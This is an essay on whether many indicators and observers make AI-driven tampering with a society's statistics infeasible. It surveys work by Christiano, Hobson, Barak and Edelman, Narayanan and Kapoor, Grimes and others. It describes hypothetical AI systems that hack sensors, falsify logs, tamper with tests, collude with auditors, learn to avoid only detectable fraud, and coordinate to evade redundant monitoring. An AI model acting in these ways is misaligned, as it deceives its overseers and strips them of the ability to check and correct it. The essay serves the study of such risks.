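# Whether redundant indicators and many observers make societal-scale tampering infeasible

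## What is tampering on the scale of a society, and what is disputed about it?

Societies judge how they are doing by figures such as the inflation rate, the crime rate, company profits, and the share of people who tell pollsters they are content. Hardly anyone can check these figures in person. If AI systems ran most of an economy, including police records and payrolls, and the published numbers showed crime falling and incomes rising, how would anyone know whether this was true? Some argue that a falsehood that large could not last, because too many other records would contradict it and too many people would have a reason to investigate. Others argue that the other records could also be false and the people investigating could also be misled.

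An indicator is a figure that people use to judge something they cannot observe directly. Most indicators that matter in politics are aggregates, which statisticians compile from many observations. For example, they compile a price index from thousands of shop prices and a crime rate from thousands of police reports. A source is anything through which people get information about the world, such as a survey, sensor, newspaper, market price or audit. An observer is a person, organisation or AI system that can compare sources and raise an alarm. Tampering means changing what a source reports without changing the thing it is supposed to report on.

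Tampering can make a statistic wrong without falsifying any of the records behind it. In a comment under Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a forum post on how advanced AI might go wrong, Donald Hobson imagines an AI system told to reduce crime rates. It makes the crime report forms longer. Fewer victims finish the form, so recorded crime falls while the streets remain as dangerous as before.

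Tampering is societal in scale when it distorts indicators that a whole population relies on, for long enough to change what governments, investors or voters decide. Someone can corrupt either the individual observations behind an aggregate or the office that adds them up. The observations are many and scattered. The office is a single target, but it holds raw records that contradict the false total. Hobson's longer form corrupts the scattered observations with little effort, since one change of procedure reduces the number of reports at every police station.

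### Tampering, gaming and honest error

A figure can mislead without anyone tampering with it. Examples in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) help to distinguish tampering from gaming and honest error. A teacher who changes pupils' test scores is tampering. A teacher who drills pupils in test-taking technique is gaming, which means changing the world in a way that improves the indicator but not the outcome it stands for. The drilled pupils do answer more questions correctly, and the scores record this accurately, but the scores become a worse measure of what the pupils have learned. Honest error involves no attempt to influence the indicator. For example, wind gauges can read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for.

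The difference matters because an extra source helps reveal the truth only if it could give a different result from the first. Marking the papers a second time exposes the altered scores, but it confirms the scores of the drilled pupils, whose weakness shows only in a different kind of test. Similarly, a second wind gauge of the same make will repeat the first one's error.

The economist Charles Goodhart stated Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy: a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms behind the law, the simplest of which can occur without dishonesty. In this mechanism, the indicator is M = G + noise, where G is the thing people care about. Selecting the cases with the highest M favors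 cases with high G, but also cases where the noise happens to be high. If G and the noise both follow a bell curve with the same spread, a case that scores ten points above average on M is, on average, only five points above average on G.

Other mechanisms involve someone with an interest in the number. Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's, holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it. The indicators on which the most depends therefore most deserve checking. But by Goodhart's law, they will usually show some gap from reality even when nobody has touched the data, so a gap alone is weak evidence of tampering.

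### From one AI system to a whole society

Researchers call a smaller version of this problem measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines it as an AI system interfering with several measurements at once so that they show success even though the result people wanted has not come about. The paper classes this as a kind of "specification gaming", using "gaming" in a broader sense than the one that fits the drilled pupils.

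One of the paper's toy cases, from a set built to test detection methods, is a short computer program with a diamond in a vault. Three checks test for the diamond: the shine of the shiniest object in the vault, the hardness of the hardest, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one variant, some lines of code add a rock as hard as a diamond, fix the shine reading at the right value and overwrite the description, so all three checks pass even though other lines remove the diamond. The paper also gives a more practical example, in which an AI system in charge of a power plant might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, or might hack the meters. Hacking the meters is tampering, but the resale is gaming, because the meters correctly record power that reaches customers.

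Another of their illustrations shows why several measurements can help. Two cameras watch the diamond. If an AI system hacks only one, the footage from the two cameras is blatantly inconsistent, and the owner knows something is wrong. If it hacks both and the fake footage is good, the tampering leaves no trace. Redundancy therefore protects strongly against partial tampering but not at all against complete tampering, so how much it helps depends largely on how hard it is to get from one to the other without making a mistake.

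AI researchers still use the concept. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents that rewrite the software around them, where a corrupted component can carry over into later versions and the damage can compound.

Tampering with a whole society's information is harder than in these laboratory cases in some ways and easier in others. Roger and colleagues have in mind an overseer who decides what to measure and looks at the results soon after the AI system acts, usually within perhaps a week. A national economy has no such overseer. The sources of information about it belong to ministries, firms, newspapers and foreign banks with conflicting interests, so capturing them all is far harder. But many of the outcomes take years to show, and nobody has a complete list of the sources.

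### Where the worry comes from

The fear that AI might bring this about on a large scale owes much to Part I of Christiano's post. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants takes understanding, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between increasing wealth on paper and increasing effective control over resources. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for whatever improves the measurement.

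Christiano then expects human deliberation, which now does much to steer society, to lose influence to reasoning developed by trial and error. People would try to use that reasoning for their own goals by giving it proxies for what they care about, but over time the proxies would diverge from those goals. Companies would increasingly profit through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and raise the reported sense of security by hiding their failures.

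For a while people would notice these problems and fix the proxies. As the system grew more complex, fixing them would become too hard for human reasoning, and the work would pass to systems that also use trial and error to pursue something easy to measure. Christiano doubts there would be any moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a time, and such a system would be optimising, among other things, to appear prosperous.

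This scenario mixes gaming with tampering. The companies are gaming, because their profits are real and an honest auditor would confirm them. The police force is tampering, because it suppresses complaints. Additional ordinary sources, such as a survey of crime victims, would help much in exposing the police but little in exposing the companies.

Christiano was also more hopeful about the crudest form of tampering than the post might suggest. When Carl Shulman reminded him in the comments of his earlier descriptions of AI systems secretly reprogramming the camera, Christiano replied that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He added that most plausible paths to corrupting sensors pass through intermediate stages with hints that a weaker AI system could recognise. He thought this protection would break down eventually, but quite late.

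### The two positions

On the optimistic view, redundancy makes tampering on this scale infeasible in practice. A false crime rate has to be consistent with hospital admissions, insurance claims and what people see on their own street, and a false inflation rate with the prices in shops. Journalists, opposition parties and traders can all gain from exposing a discrepancy. Hobson thinks that people would quickly see through the longer forms, and that an AI system would have to go through many rounds of discovery and repair before it found a method that nobody noticed. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, cites research on agency, which studies what goes wrong when one party acts for another. Economists in that field typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find limited losses. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble,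 all else equal.

On the pessimistic view, this protection works only as long as sources and observers fail independently, and heavy reliance on AI could end that. Christiano's (2023) talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a world where AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades, and do most of the work of detecting and correcting other AI systems' bad behaviour. Because people could no longer follow the systems' decisions, they would train them on measured results, and in some situations corrupting the measurements could be the best way to score well. Many sources could then go wrong together, or events could move too fast for people to scrutinise.

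Hanson and Christiano agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Hanson's list of what makes agents hard to control includes actions hidden from the principal and from other agents, and agents that coordinate easily, which is close to what Christiano fears. Christiano expects AI systems to keep one another in check in the good futures as well as the bad ones. Both accept that watchers matter, but they disagree about whether the conditions that let watchers do their job will last.

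### Four conditions for protection

Redundancy protects a society from a false figure only if four conditions all hold. Hobson's crime forms are again the example.

1. Conflict: the false figure disagrees with some other source. Recorded assaults fall while hospitals treat as many stab wounds as before.
2. Notice: an observer carries out a cross-check, a comparison of sources that should agree if all are truthful, and sees the disagreement. Hospital records that nobody sets beside the police figures protect no one.
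3. Belief: the people who can act on the warning accept it. The police will have innocent explanations to offer, and since honest indicators drift apart too, some of those explanations will be right.
4. Time: correction comes before the decisions that rest on the false figure have done harm that nobody can reverse. If the city has disbanded half its patrols by then, exposing the figure is not enough.

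The protection works only if every condition holds, so the chances multiply. If each condition holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it held, the protection works about 66 per cent of the time. Adding enough sources to make conflict all but certain, at 999 in 1,000, raises that only to about 73 per cent if the other chances stay the same. These numbers are invented to illustrate why counting sources is not enough to establish whether the protection works. Extra sources mainly make conflict more likely. They may also help with belief, since five contradicting records persuade better than one, but they do little to hurry a government that does not want to correct itself.

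Optimists and pessimists disagree largely about which condition would fail first. The optimistic case is strongest on conflict and notice, because events leave many traces and many people profit from reading them. Some pessimists doubt that the sources would conflict, since they could all be hacked to agree, like the two cameras but on a larger scale. Others can grant that sources will conflict and that somebody will notice, but still expect the protection to fail because people won't know what to believe. In Christiano's later scenario, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones. Still others think the weak point is time, because machines may act on a figure long before people finish arguing about it.

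Two people can therefore draw opposite lessons from the same episode. For example, a statistics office might publish false inflation figures and continue for years, even though private economists work out the true rate within months. An optimist can point out that the false figures fooled few specialists, while a pessimist can reply that every pension and bond payment tied to the official index was still calculated from them.

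## Why might many sources and observers make it infeasible?

A government that wants to overstate economic growth has to change more than one number. Statisticians measure gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, by separately adding up what firms produce, what people and firms earn, and what buyers spend. The three totals should match apart from measurement error. Suppose the government invents an extra billion in factory output. Wages and profits should then be a billion higher in total, which should raise income tax receipts. The goods should also have been sold at home, which should raise sales tax receipts, sold abroad, where another country's customs office should have a record of them, or stored in a warehouse.

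### Figures that have to agree

Similarly, a new factory job shows up in payroll tax records, household employment surveys, and the factory's electricity use. Anyone who falsely reports 100,000 new jobs has to alter all of these or risk someone comparing them and noticing the mismatch.

The work of keeping false figures consistent grows quickly with the number of indicators. Twenty indicators form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Assume that every pair is linked tightly enough for a false figure to clash with a true one. Falsifying one indicator then creates 19 clashes, and falsifying k of them creates k × (20 − k), which is 75 clashes for five false indicators and 100 for ten. After that the number falls, reaching zero when all twenty are false, but the falsifier must then keep 190 pairs of invented figures consistent every month. Anyone who takes over the indicators gradually must also pass through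 the stage when about half are false and clashes are most numerous.

Real indicators are less closely linked than this. Export figures are almost useless for checking burglary figures, and even closely related figures differ when both are honest. One country's exports are another's imports, but exporting countries usually value goods at the port of departure, while importing countries add freight and insurance. A small falsification can therefore go unnoticed, because people already expect the two figures to differ.

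Tampering with growth figures becomes harder to hide over time. If a government overstates growth by two percentage points every year, after ten years it is claiming an economy about a fifth larger than the real one. Electricity use, freight and tax receipts will not have grown to match. Going back to accurate growth rates doesn't remove the gap, because the reported level of GDP stays too high until someone revises it.

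The price index is a weak point. Statisticians calculate real growth by removing the effect of rising prices from growth in the money value of output. If the money value rises 10 per cent and prices rise 9 per cent, real growth is about 0.9 per cent. If the government publishes an inflation rate of 6 per cent instead, real growth becomes about 3.8 per cent without anyone altering an invoice, a payroll or a customs form. The three money totals for GDP still agree. Only sources that bear on prices or physical quantities can expose this lie, so the number of useful cross-checks may be far below 190. The consistency argument is therefore weaker against someone who changes how statisticians interpret economic activity than against someone who invents it.

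### People with a reason to look

Inconsistent figures can expose tampering only if someone reads them, and the optimist's second point is that many people gain from doing so. A reporter gets a story and an opposition party gets an issue for the next election. A company that loses customers to a rival with implausibly good results wants to know how the rival does it. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, can make money by finding a fraud before others do. Foreign governments want to know how strong their competitors are, and lenders want to know whether they will be repaid.

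Observers don't all want the same thing, which makes it hard to buy them off together. A falsifier has to satisfy or silence every one of them, because the falsehood fails if even one exposes it and is believed. To use invented figures, if 50 observers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing a falsehood in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. This result depends heavily on independence, and fifty reporters who all rely on the same database are closer to one observer than to fifty.

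Observers with a motive to find the truth may also lack a motive to publish it. An investor who works out the true inflation rate may prefer to trade on it quietly. An intelligence agency may keep its findings about a foreign economy secret to avoid revealing how it got them. Checking costs money and everyone benefits from the result, so each observer may wait for another to pay.

For AI systems, much depends on whom the tampering harms. A firm whose AI bookkeeper fakes the accounts will make bad decisions and may end up in court, much like a firm with a dishonest human bookkeeper. It has good reason to investigate, and even a very capable system would have difficulty hiding the damage indefinitely, because some of the losses would show. The incentive reverses when the harm falls on other people. If an AI system understates a factory's pollution, the owner saves money while the neighbours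 breathe the smoke. The argument that tampering is infeasible then depends on the neighbours or a regulator to do the checking.

### Large secrets leak

Insiders can also expose a falsehood. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes built it to test claims such as that the moon landings were faked, but it applies to any deception that needs many knowing participants.

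Each of N insiders has a small chance p of giving the secret away in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody does so in that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a yearly rate of failure. The chance of exposure within t years is then

1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

Grimes's lowest estimate of p is 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four chances in a million per person per year. With 2,521 insiders, the yearly rate is about 0.0103, and the chance of exposure over five years is 5 per cent. With ten times as many insiders, the five-year chance is about 39 per cent.

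By this estimate, a secret shared by 2,521 people has a 95 per cent chance of lasting five years. Exposure is therefore far from guaranteed, although Grimes chose his assumptions to favour the conspirators. He estimated p from three scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. In each case he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders, though far fewer can have known about the programme. Overcounting insiders lowers the estimated chance that any one of them will leak the secret.

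The FBI case gives a p of 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times higher. With that value, the chance of exposure within five years in the same example rises from 5 per cent to about 90 per cent. The model therefore supports the claim that secrets get harder to keep as more people share them, but it can't establish how large a deception must be to be infeasible.

Its results for very large groups also need care. The yearly rate in the formula can never exceed 1, so even with millions of insiders a 95 per cent chance of exposure takes about three years. Grimes's 2016 estimate for a cancer cure suppressed by about 714,000 drug company employees was 3.17 years. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes calculated by the week instead of the year, and 886,640 drug company employees reached the same 95 per cent in 45 weeks. The change of unit accounts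 for most of the difference, but it hardly matters for groups of a few thousand. An error that Grimes fixed soon after the first paper, in *Correction* (2016), also matters little, since it affected only groups whose size changes over time.

A more serious objection is that all three scandals became public. Plots that nobody exposed can't enter the data, and their members may have been much more discreet. Grimes raises this objection himself but thinks his other cautious choices outweigh it. They may for these three cases, but we can't tell from them how many secrets have been kept, and a falsifier who hopes to succeed would imitate the kept secrets rather than PRISM.

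Grimes's own cases suggest that a conspiracy can survive a leak, although his model also assumes that a single leak would end it. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI whistle-blower, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about the laboratory's methods between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972.

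Only people who know about a deception can leak it. Thousands of officials could hand out a longer crime report form, as in Hobson's example, without any of them knowing that its purpose is to discourage victims from reporting crimes.

AI systems raise a further difficulty, because copies of a system may not leak independently of one another as people do. If each of 1,000 human insiders independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 37 per cent. If copies of one AI system always made the same choice, and had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing to leak, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be 99.9 per cent, whether there was one copy or 1,000.

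Perfect agreement among copies is an extreme assumption, since they receive different instructions and see different things. Investigators can also question a copy thousands of times and read its logs, which they can't do with a civil servant. It is not known whether copies would leak more or less than people, and p for copies can't be estimated from three scandals among human employees.

### Corruption that starts small

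Someone who ends up controlling every source will usually have started with a few. The optimist's fourth point is that these early attempts are likely to be clumsy, and that people can learn from them while still controlling the other sources.

Carl Shulman challenged Christiano on this in their 2019 exchange, quoting Christiano's earlier argument that controlling what reaches a sensor is easier than making the world good because far fewer constraints apply. Even a human-level system might find plans that are very hard to detect, such as working with an outside attacker who corrupts the sensor for it, or placing a copy of itself on another server to help arrange the corruption.

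Christiano's reply, that a weaker AI could recognise hints of corruption along the way, depends on how developers train AI systems. They train many systems with a reward, a score that makes the behaviour behind it more or less likely in future. If the weaker AI gave suspicious behaviour a low reward, the system would learn to avoid it. The weaker AI would only need to be clever enough to spot the beginnings of a scheme. Christiano thought that avoiding such overt failures was "radically easier" than the whole problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

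He expected this protection to fail only late in the development of AI, which need not be many years away. In the same exchange, he wrote that the period in which people lose control could look brief to an onlooker, because he expected it shortly before an extremely rapid technological transformation. He guessed that about a year might separate things going wrong from an outright takeover by machines. The protection could therefore fail before a statistics office has finished revising its figures.

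Shulman was more optimistic about the early stages in one respect. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI, and would largely reverse harms such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks. But he also thought that if people lost the power to reverse such harms, they would lose nearly all control before long.

Catching early attempts can also backfire. If developers penalise every case of tampering they discover, a system may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds they discover. For a time, developers would find no tampering in either case, so they couldn't tell from their records which the system had learned.

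Critics of *What failure looks like* argued in 2019 from historical precedent that people notice when an optimisation method goes wrong. George Dantzig, who invented a widely used method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints, once used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day, and Dantzig gave up on the computer's diets. The critics argued that people typically try a new tool on everything, find out where it fails and stop using it there. They added that if AI were going to push society towards easily measured goals, some sign should already have been visible.

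The precedent does show that crude failures get corrected, but Dantzig could read the answer, see at once that it was absurd, and ignore it. In Christiano's scenario, the systems act without waiting for approval and their errors look like success. The lack of visible damage in 2019 was also weak evidence against the scenario, which concerns an economy that AI largely runs, because AI then played only a small economic role.

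### How far the optimists go

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that observers will have AI too. They compare AI systems that pursue long-term goals with people helped by AI systems built for short-term tasks, whose results people can judge on their own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. In their view, superior intelligence brings diminishing returns over long horizons, because the world is chaotic and even the best forecaster soon does little better than a rule of thumb. A system that plots for years would therefore have no overwhelming advantage over people with good short-term tools. Those tools could also monitor other AI systems, protect computers against hacking and detect misinformation.

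Barak and Edelman discuss a case close to tampering, in which an AI programmer is rewarded for passing tests and also writes the tests for its own future work. It might write a faulty test, accepting a low score today to get easy high scores later. They think this worry is unfounded, because developers train the system to do well on each task separately and not to maximise its total reward over time. This is a reasonable answer to long-term scheming, but it does not cover a system that fakes the result of its current task, which requires no long-term plan. Many systems could do that at once without conspiring. Part of their case also rests on the state of AI in 2022, when training by reward had had little success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it for their leading models.

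Barak and Edelman dispute the claim that AI will escape human control. They explicitly set aside what people might do with AI, including spreading misinformation, and do not discuss official statistics. Even on loss of control, they say only that current evidence does not justify the assumptions behind the fear, and that those assumptions may still turn out to be true.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, place more weight on institutions. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will keep control of important decisions. An AI system would have to prove itself in less critical work before being trusted with more critical work. Financial controls, safety regulation and audits would add protection. They regard deception by AI systems as an important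 but ordinary engineering problem in which defenders have some advantages, such as being able to examine a system's internal workings and use AI to detect deception.

One of their examples shows both the value and the limits of such checks. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis. The internal accuracy figure was misleading without any tampering. Use in hospitals revealed the problem, but by then they were already relying on the tool for real patients.

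Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about the observers on whom the optimistic argument depends. Their list of serious risks includes the decline of the free press, polluted information and the erosion of trust. They warn that when many applications rely on one AI model, attackers can exploit a weakness in it across all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They want governments to protect the press and prevent the concentration of power, which suggests they don't think societies are already safe from large-scale deception.

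Barak and Edelman argue that people with AI tools can compete with hostile AI systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions can keep such systems under control. Neither pair claims that societal-scale tampering is infeasible. Making that stronger claim requires combining their arguments with the links between indicators, the motives of observers and the tendency of secrets to leak.

### What the argument takes for granted

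That stronger claim holds only if the falsifier can't control some of the records. The three ways of measuring GDP provide less protection than they appear to if one office compiles all of them from the same company returns. Foreign customs records provide more, because the falsifier would need another government's help to alter them.

Observers must also be able to get the records and publish what they find. A government can stop releasing a statistic, limit access to the raw data or prosecute anyone who publishes a rival estimate. People still have reasons to investigate under such a government, but doing so becomes harder and riskier.

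If the argument relies on leaks, enough participants must recognise the falsehood and decide independently whether to reveal it. If it relies on early warnings, the systems that watch for small acts of tampering must be honest and improve fast enough to keep up with the systems they watch.

Finally, people must keep some way of observing the world that doesn't depend on the systems they are checking, though they need not use it often. An inspector who visits a few randomly chosen warehouses can test a national total that no one could recount in full. But if the warehouse, the shipping company and the customs offices at both ends all rely on the same AI system to count the cargo, their four matching records may all come from a single count.

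## How could AI systems corrupt many sources at once?

People who feared tampering would add more sensors, records and auditors rather than let four cargo records depend on a single count. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes an imaginary society that does this. Its people check everything several times but still lose track of what is happening.

The word "outer" in the title refers to the assumption that the AI systems end up pursuing exactly what developers train them to produce, namely results that people will judge to be good. The systems have no hidden goal, such as power for its own sake. But they aim only for results that will look good, including to anyone who investigates later.

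### A society that checks everything

At the start of the story, machine learning systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. They also manage investments, relying on audits by other AI systems. People can follow what is happening at first, but soon they can't tell why one factory design is better than another or what the robots inside are doing, so they judge by results. Shareholders get their money, customers like the products, and American cities stay safe in elaborate war games.

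In one fraud, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. In another, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a third, set in a war game, the drones defending a city let the enemy take it, as long as corrupted communications make everything there look fine.

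People discover these frauds and respond sensibly. When a later audit corrects an earlier one, they train the systems on the corrected figures and add a large penalty. They begin using satellites as well as messages from the city. They assign other auditors to check the auditors, and cameras in the auditors' offices would show anyone threatening them. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can see it happen. AI systems also predict what huge numbers of sensors should read, so that any odd reading stands out.

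No real country has attempted redundancy on this scale, and at first it works. The systems learn that a fraud discovered next year loses them more than it gains them this year. People move into beautiful new homes and, by every measure they have, become healthier and happier.

The economy becomes harder to understand. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and chief executives can explain their companies only because AI assistants tell them what to say. When people can use untraceable drones to kidnap and extort, governments add cameras and detailed records so that they can trace the attacks. AI systems build and maintain both. People assume that treaties between countries are working because nobody seems to be dying, which is also how they judge factories. One reader asked in the comments how anybody would know that nobody was dying, since people already depend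 on the news for most of what they know about the world.

People could still shut the machines down at this stage. But a country that did so alone would fall hopelessly behind its rivals militarily.

For a time, watchdogs can explain why a particular development is dangerous, and people act on their warnings. But an AI system trained to find frightening stories will always find some, and eventually nobody can tell which are true. If people send an AI auditor to investigate, it reports no problem, while one trained to be more sceptical always reports a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way they would understand. If they take a factory apart themselves, they can follow a component along the supply chain without learning what it is for, so they have to ask another AI system to find out whether the factory makes consumer goods or weapons.

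The final failure does not appear in any report. Machines insert security flaws into some sensors and destroy others too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres, replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever", and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

The timing makes this tampering harder to catch than growth figures that become less accurate every year. In Christiano's story, life really is improving in many ways until the sensors fail, so there are no earlier false reports for other records to contradict.

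### Why extra sensors only delay the failure

Christiano argues that people can judge a new sensor only by what they can already measure. Suppose a city has to choose between two camera networks, both too complicated for its engineers to understand. It can compare their pictures with those from its existing cameras and count how often each network has led to trouble elsewhere. A network with a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet will do as well on both tests as a sound one, so the city could buy a hundred networks this way and still not know whether they all had the flaw.

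The extra sensors make fraud harder, because a fraud that would have fooled one camera now has to fool a hundred. Each round of checks also removes the kinds of fraud that people already understand. To catch other kinds, someone has to imagine a fraud that hasn't happened yet and work out how to detect it. People in the story can do this, but far too slowly to keep up with the machines.

The checks also affect which failures remain possible. The systems avoid any disaster that they expect to show up on camera, so the remaining disasters are the ones that won't. One reader gave the example of an AI system that designs a car and might leave out part of the structure because no crash test depends on it. People would then die in crashes that they would have survived in a more conservatively designed car. The reader thought engineers could add a new test and have a new design in the same week,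 though someone would first have to connect the deaths with the missing part. Christiano warned in the same discussion that trying to reduce near misses could turn them into full catastrophes, because it would train the systems to stop producing the small accidents that reveal a larger danger.

In his 2023 talk, Christiano described how an AI that writes code could respond to increasingly thorough checks. It might flatter the person rating its work. If the person ran tests, it might write code that interferes with them. If people checked the code's effects in use, it might falsify the logs, or take over the server so that anyone investigating remotely would see nothing wrong. He doubted that developers would see systems move steadily from one trick to the next. Punishing the small tricks might teach a system that only a very large deception is worth attempting.

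This weakens but doesn't remove the hope that people will learn from clumsy early attempts. Christiano also thought that if the danger was real, researchers had a very good chance of producing fairly convincing demonstrations of it in the laboratory. He worried that people might need extreme evidence before they would stop.

### Three routes to the same false picture

A single AI system could falsify many sources if it had access to all of them. It would need permission to change every record that might reveal the tampering, or the ability to break in, and it would need to know each record well enough to make the false entries match. It would also have to avoid detection by other AI systems that could see the same events. Christiano thinks one misbehaving system is generally not a problem when there are many others, because the others would oppose it or alert people. The danger is greater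 where one system has replaced all the others, as in the cargo case.

Separate systems could also fail together if they share a flaw, perhaps because developers trained them on the same data. If the flaw is an innocent mistake, such as misreading a certain kind of container, the systems can all make it when they encounter the same situation, without any motive or contact with one another. Researchers can measure how often different models make the same mistakes.

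If the flaw is a willingness to deceive, each system also has to judge when deception will succeed. Christiano, who was discussing takeover rather than false records, compares this to a revolt. A system that expects the others to stay obedient will behave, because they would crush it if it rebelled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gains 1 point if its tampering succeeds and loses 9 if the others expose it. Tampering then raises its expected score only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. As long as every system puts the chance at 50 per cent, they all behave, and people see a perfect record. If every system's estimate rises to 95 per cent, they all have reason to tamper at once.

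Christiano suggests that a war could cause such a change by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond. The change could also happen as a cascade, in which each system that misbehaves makes success look more likely to the others. The easier it would be for the systems to win together, the smaller the disturbance needed to start a cascade.

In the 2021 story, AI systems can corrupt many sources at once if each is rewarded when nothing looks wrong. They don't have to be copies of one another or agree on a plan. When a reader asked why the machines all seemed to be on one side, Christiano replied that he didn't think they were. He expected them to compete all the time in ordinary ways, as the marketing systems of two burger chains compete for customers. But he thought that many systems could benefit from people being deluded, and that they would tend to bring this about. He had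 no strong view on whether this would take explicit coordination.

His other comments help explain how uncoordinated actions could combine. In this scenario, the machines that build the sensors leave security flaws that intruders can exploit as long as they keep the reports looking good. The system defending a city lets invaders in on the same condition. Neither loses reward, because no bad report follows. This requires that rewards depend on appearances, that people can't check what is really happening, and that no inspector system would gain by exposing the others.

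This scenario also requires the AI systems to want what their training rewarded, which Christiano considered one of its least realistic parts. A system might instead learn to care about something unrelated to human approval. It would then have no need to falsify the crime rate once people could no longer take back the resources it controlled. He thought that failures of this kind would usually come somewhat earlier and look different. AI systems might therefore falsify a whole society's information on the way to taking control, but many could take control without doing so.

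### Would something else go wrong first?

Christiano's story assumes that alignment is harder than he expects and that society handles AI more competently than he expects, and it ends worse than he expects. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile in each respect and didn't offer it as his best guess. These figures can't be multiplied to give a probability for the whole story, because harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely.

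When a reader asked how such a competent society could do worse than he expected, he replied that he expects people to have more time to work on the problem and to make much more progress. The story's world goes from somewhat strange to completely transformed in about three years, while his own guess ranged from three years to thirty. In the 2023 talk, he called its conclusions speculative and put their likelihood at "tens of percent".

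He also doubted that a real society would be so competent and unified. AI systems might commit widespread fraud and theft much earlier, and the institutions that should stop them might collapse, which would be a visible disaster.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued in the comments that other failures seemed more likely to happen before the sensors failed, which would change the scenario. Governments, political factions and individuals could aim AI-powered propaganda at one another until people went "collectively insane". Researchers would also use AI to improve alignment, and might permanently build subtle philosophical errors into the resulting systems.

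Christiano answered that the AI systems in the story are good enough to protect people from propaganda by screening incoming messages. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. In the story, developers also already use methods for alignment research like those Dai had in mind, or better ones.

Dai pressed Christiano on conversations about right and wrong, where someone could use an AI system to win a person over to an ideology through what looks like an ordinary discussion. A filter can't block a false argument if neither people nor the filter can identify which arguments are sound. Christiano replied that the filter might detect a long run of messages pushing towards the same conclusion. But he wrote that the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, even though it didn't seem especially hard in principle.

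Dai's objection is a reason to think a hidden sensor failure is less likely, but it is no reason to rely on redundancy. Even when sensors are accurate, propaganda can keep people from believing a warning, and they won't act on one they don't believe.

A reader raised a more hopeful objection, asking why people wouldn't use AI negotiators to arrange an international halt while they were still frightened enough to want one. Christiano thought this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure.

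### Losing influence while the figures stay true

People could also lose control without anyone falsifying anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because they can't run without human participation. People can steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting, but much of their influence comes from being needed. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, so firms have to please ordinary buyers and attract ordinary workers. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Customs tend to disappear if they ruin the communities that practise them.

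AI would weaken people's influence by taking over their work. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them, and the same could happen in a state that relied on taxes from AI companies. This could happen without any AI system lying or seeking power. Each could do what its owner asked while firms that kept people in charge lost business to firms that didn't.

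Under these conditions, GDP could grow quickly and crime could really fall, so a second measure of either would confirm the first. In Christiano's story, people learn the truth too late, whereas here they might learn it early but no longer have the power to change anything.

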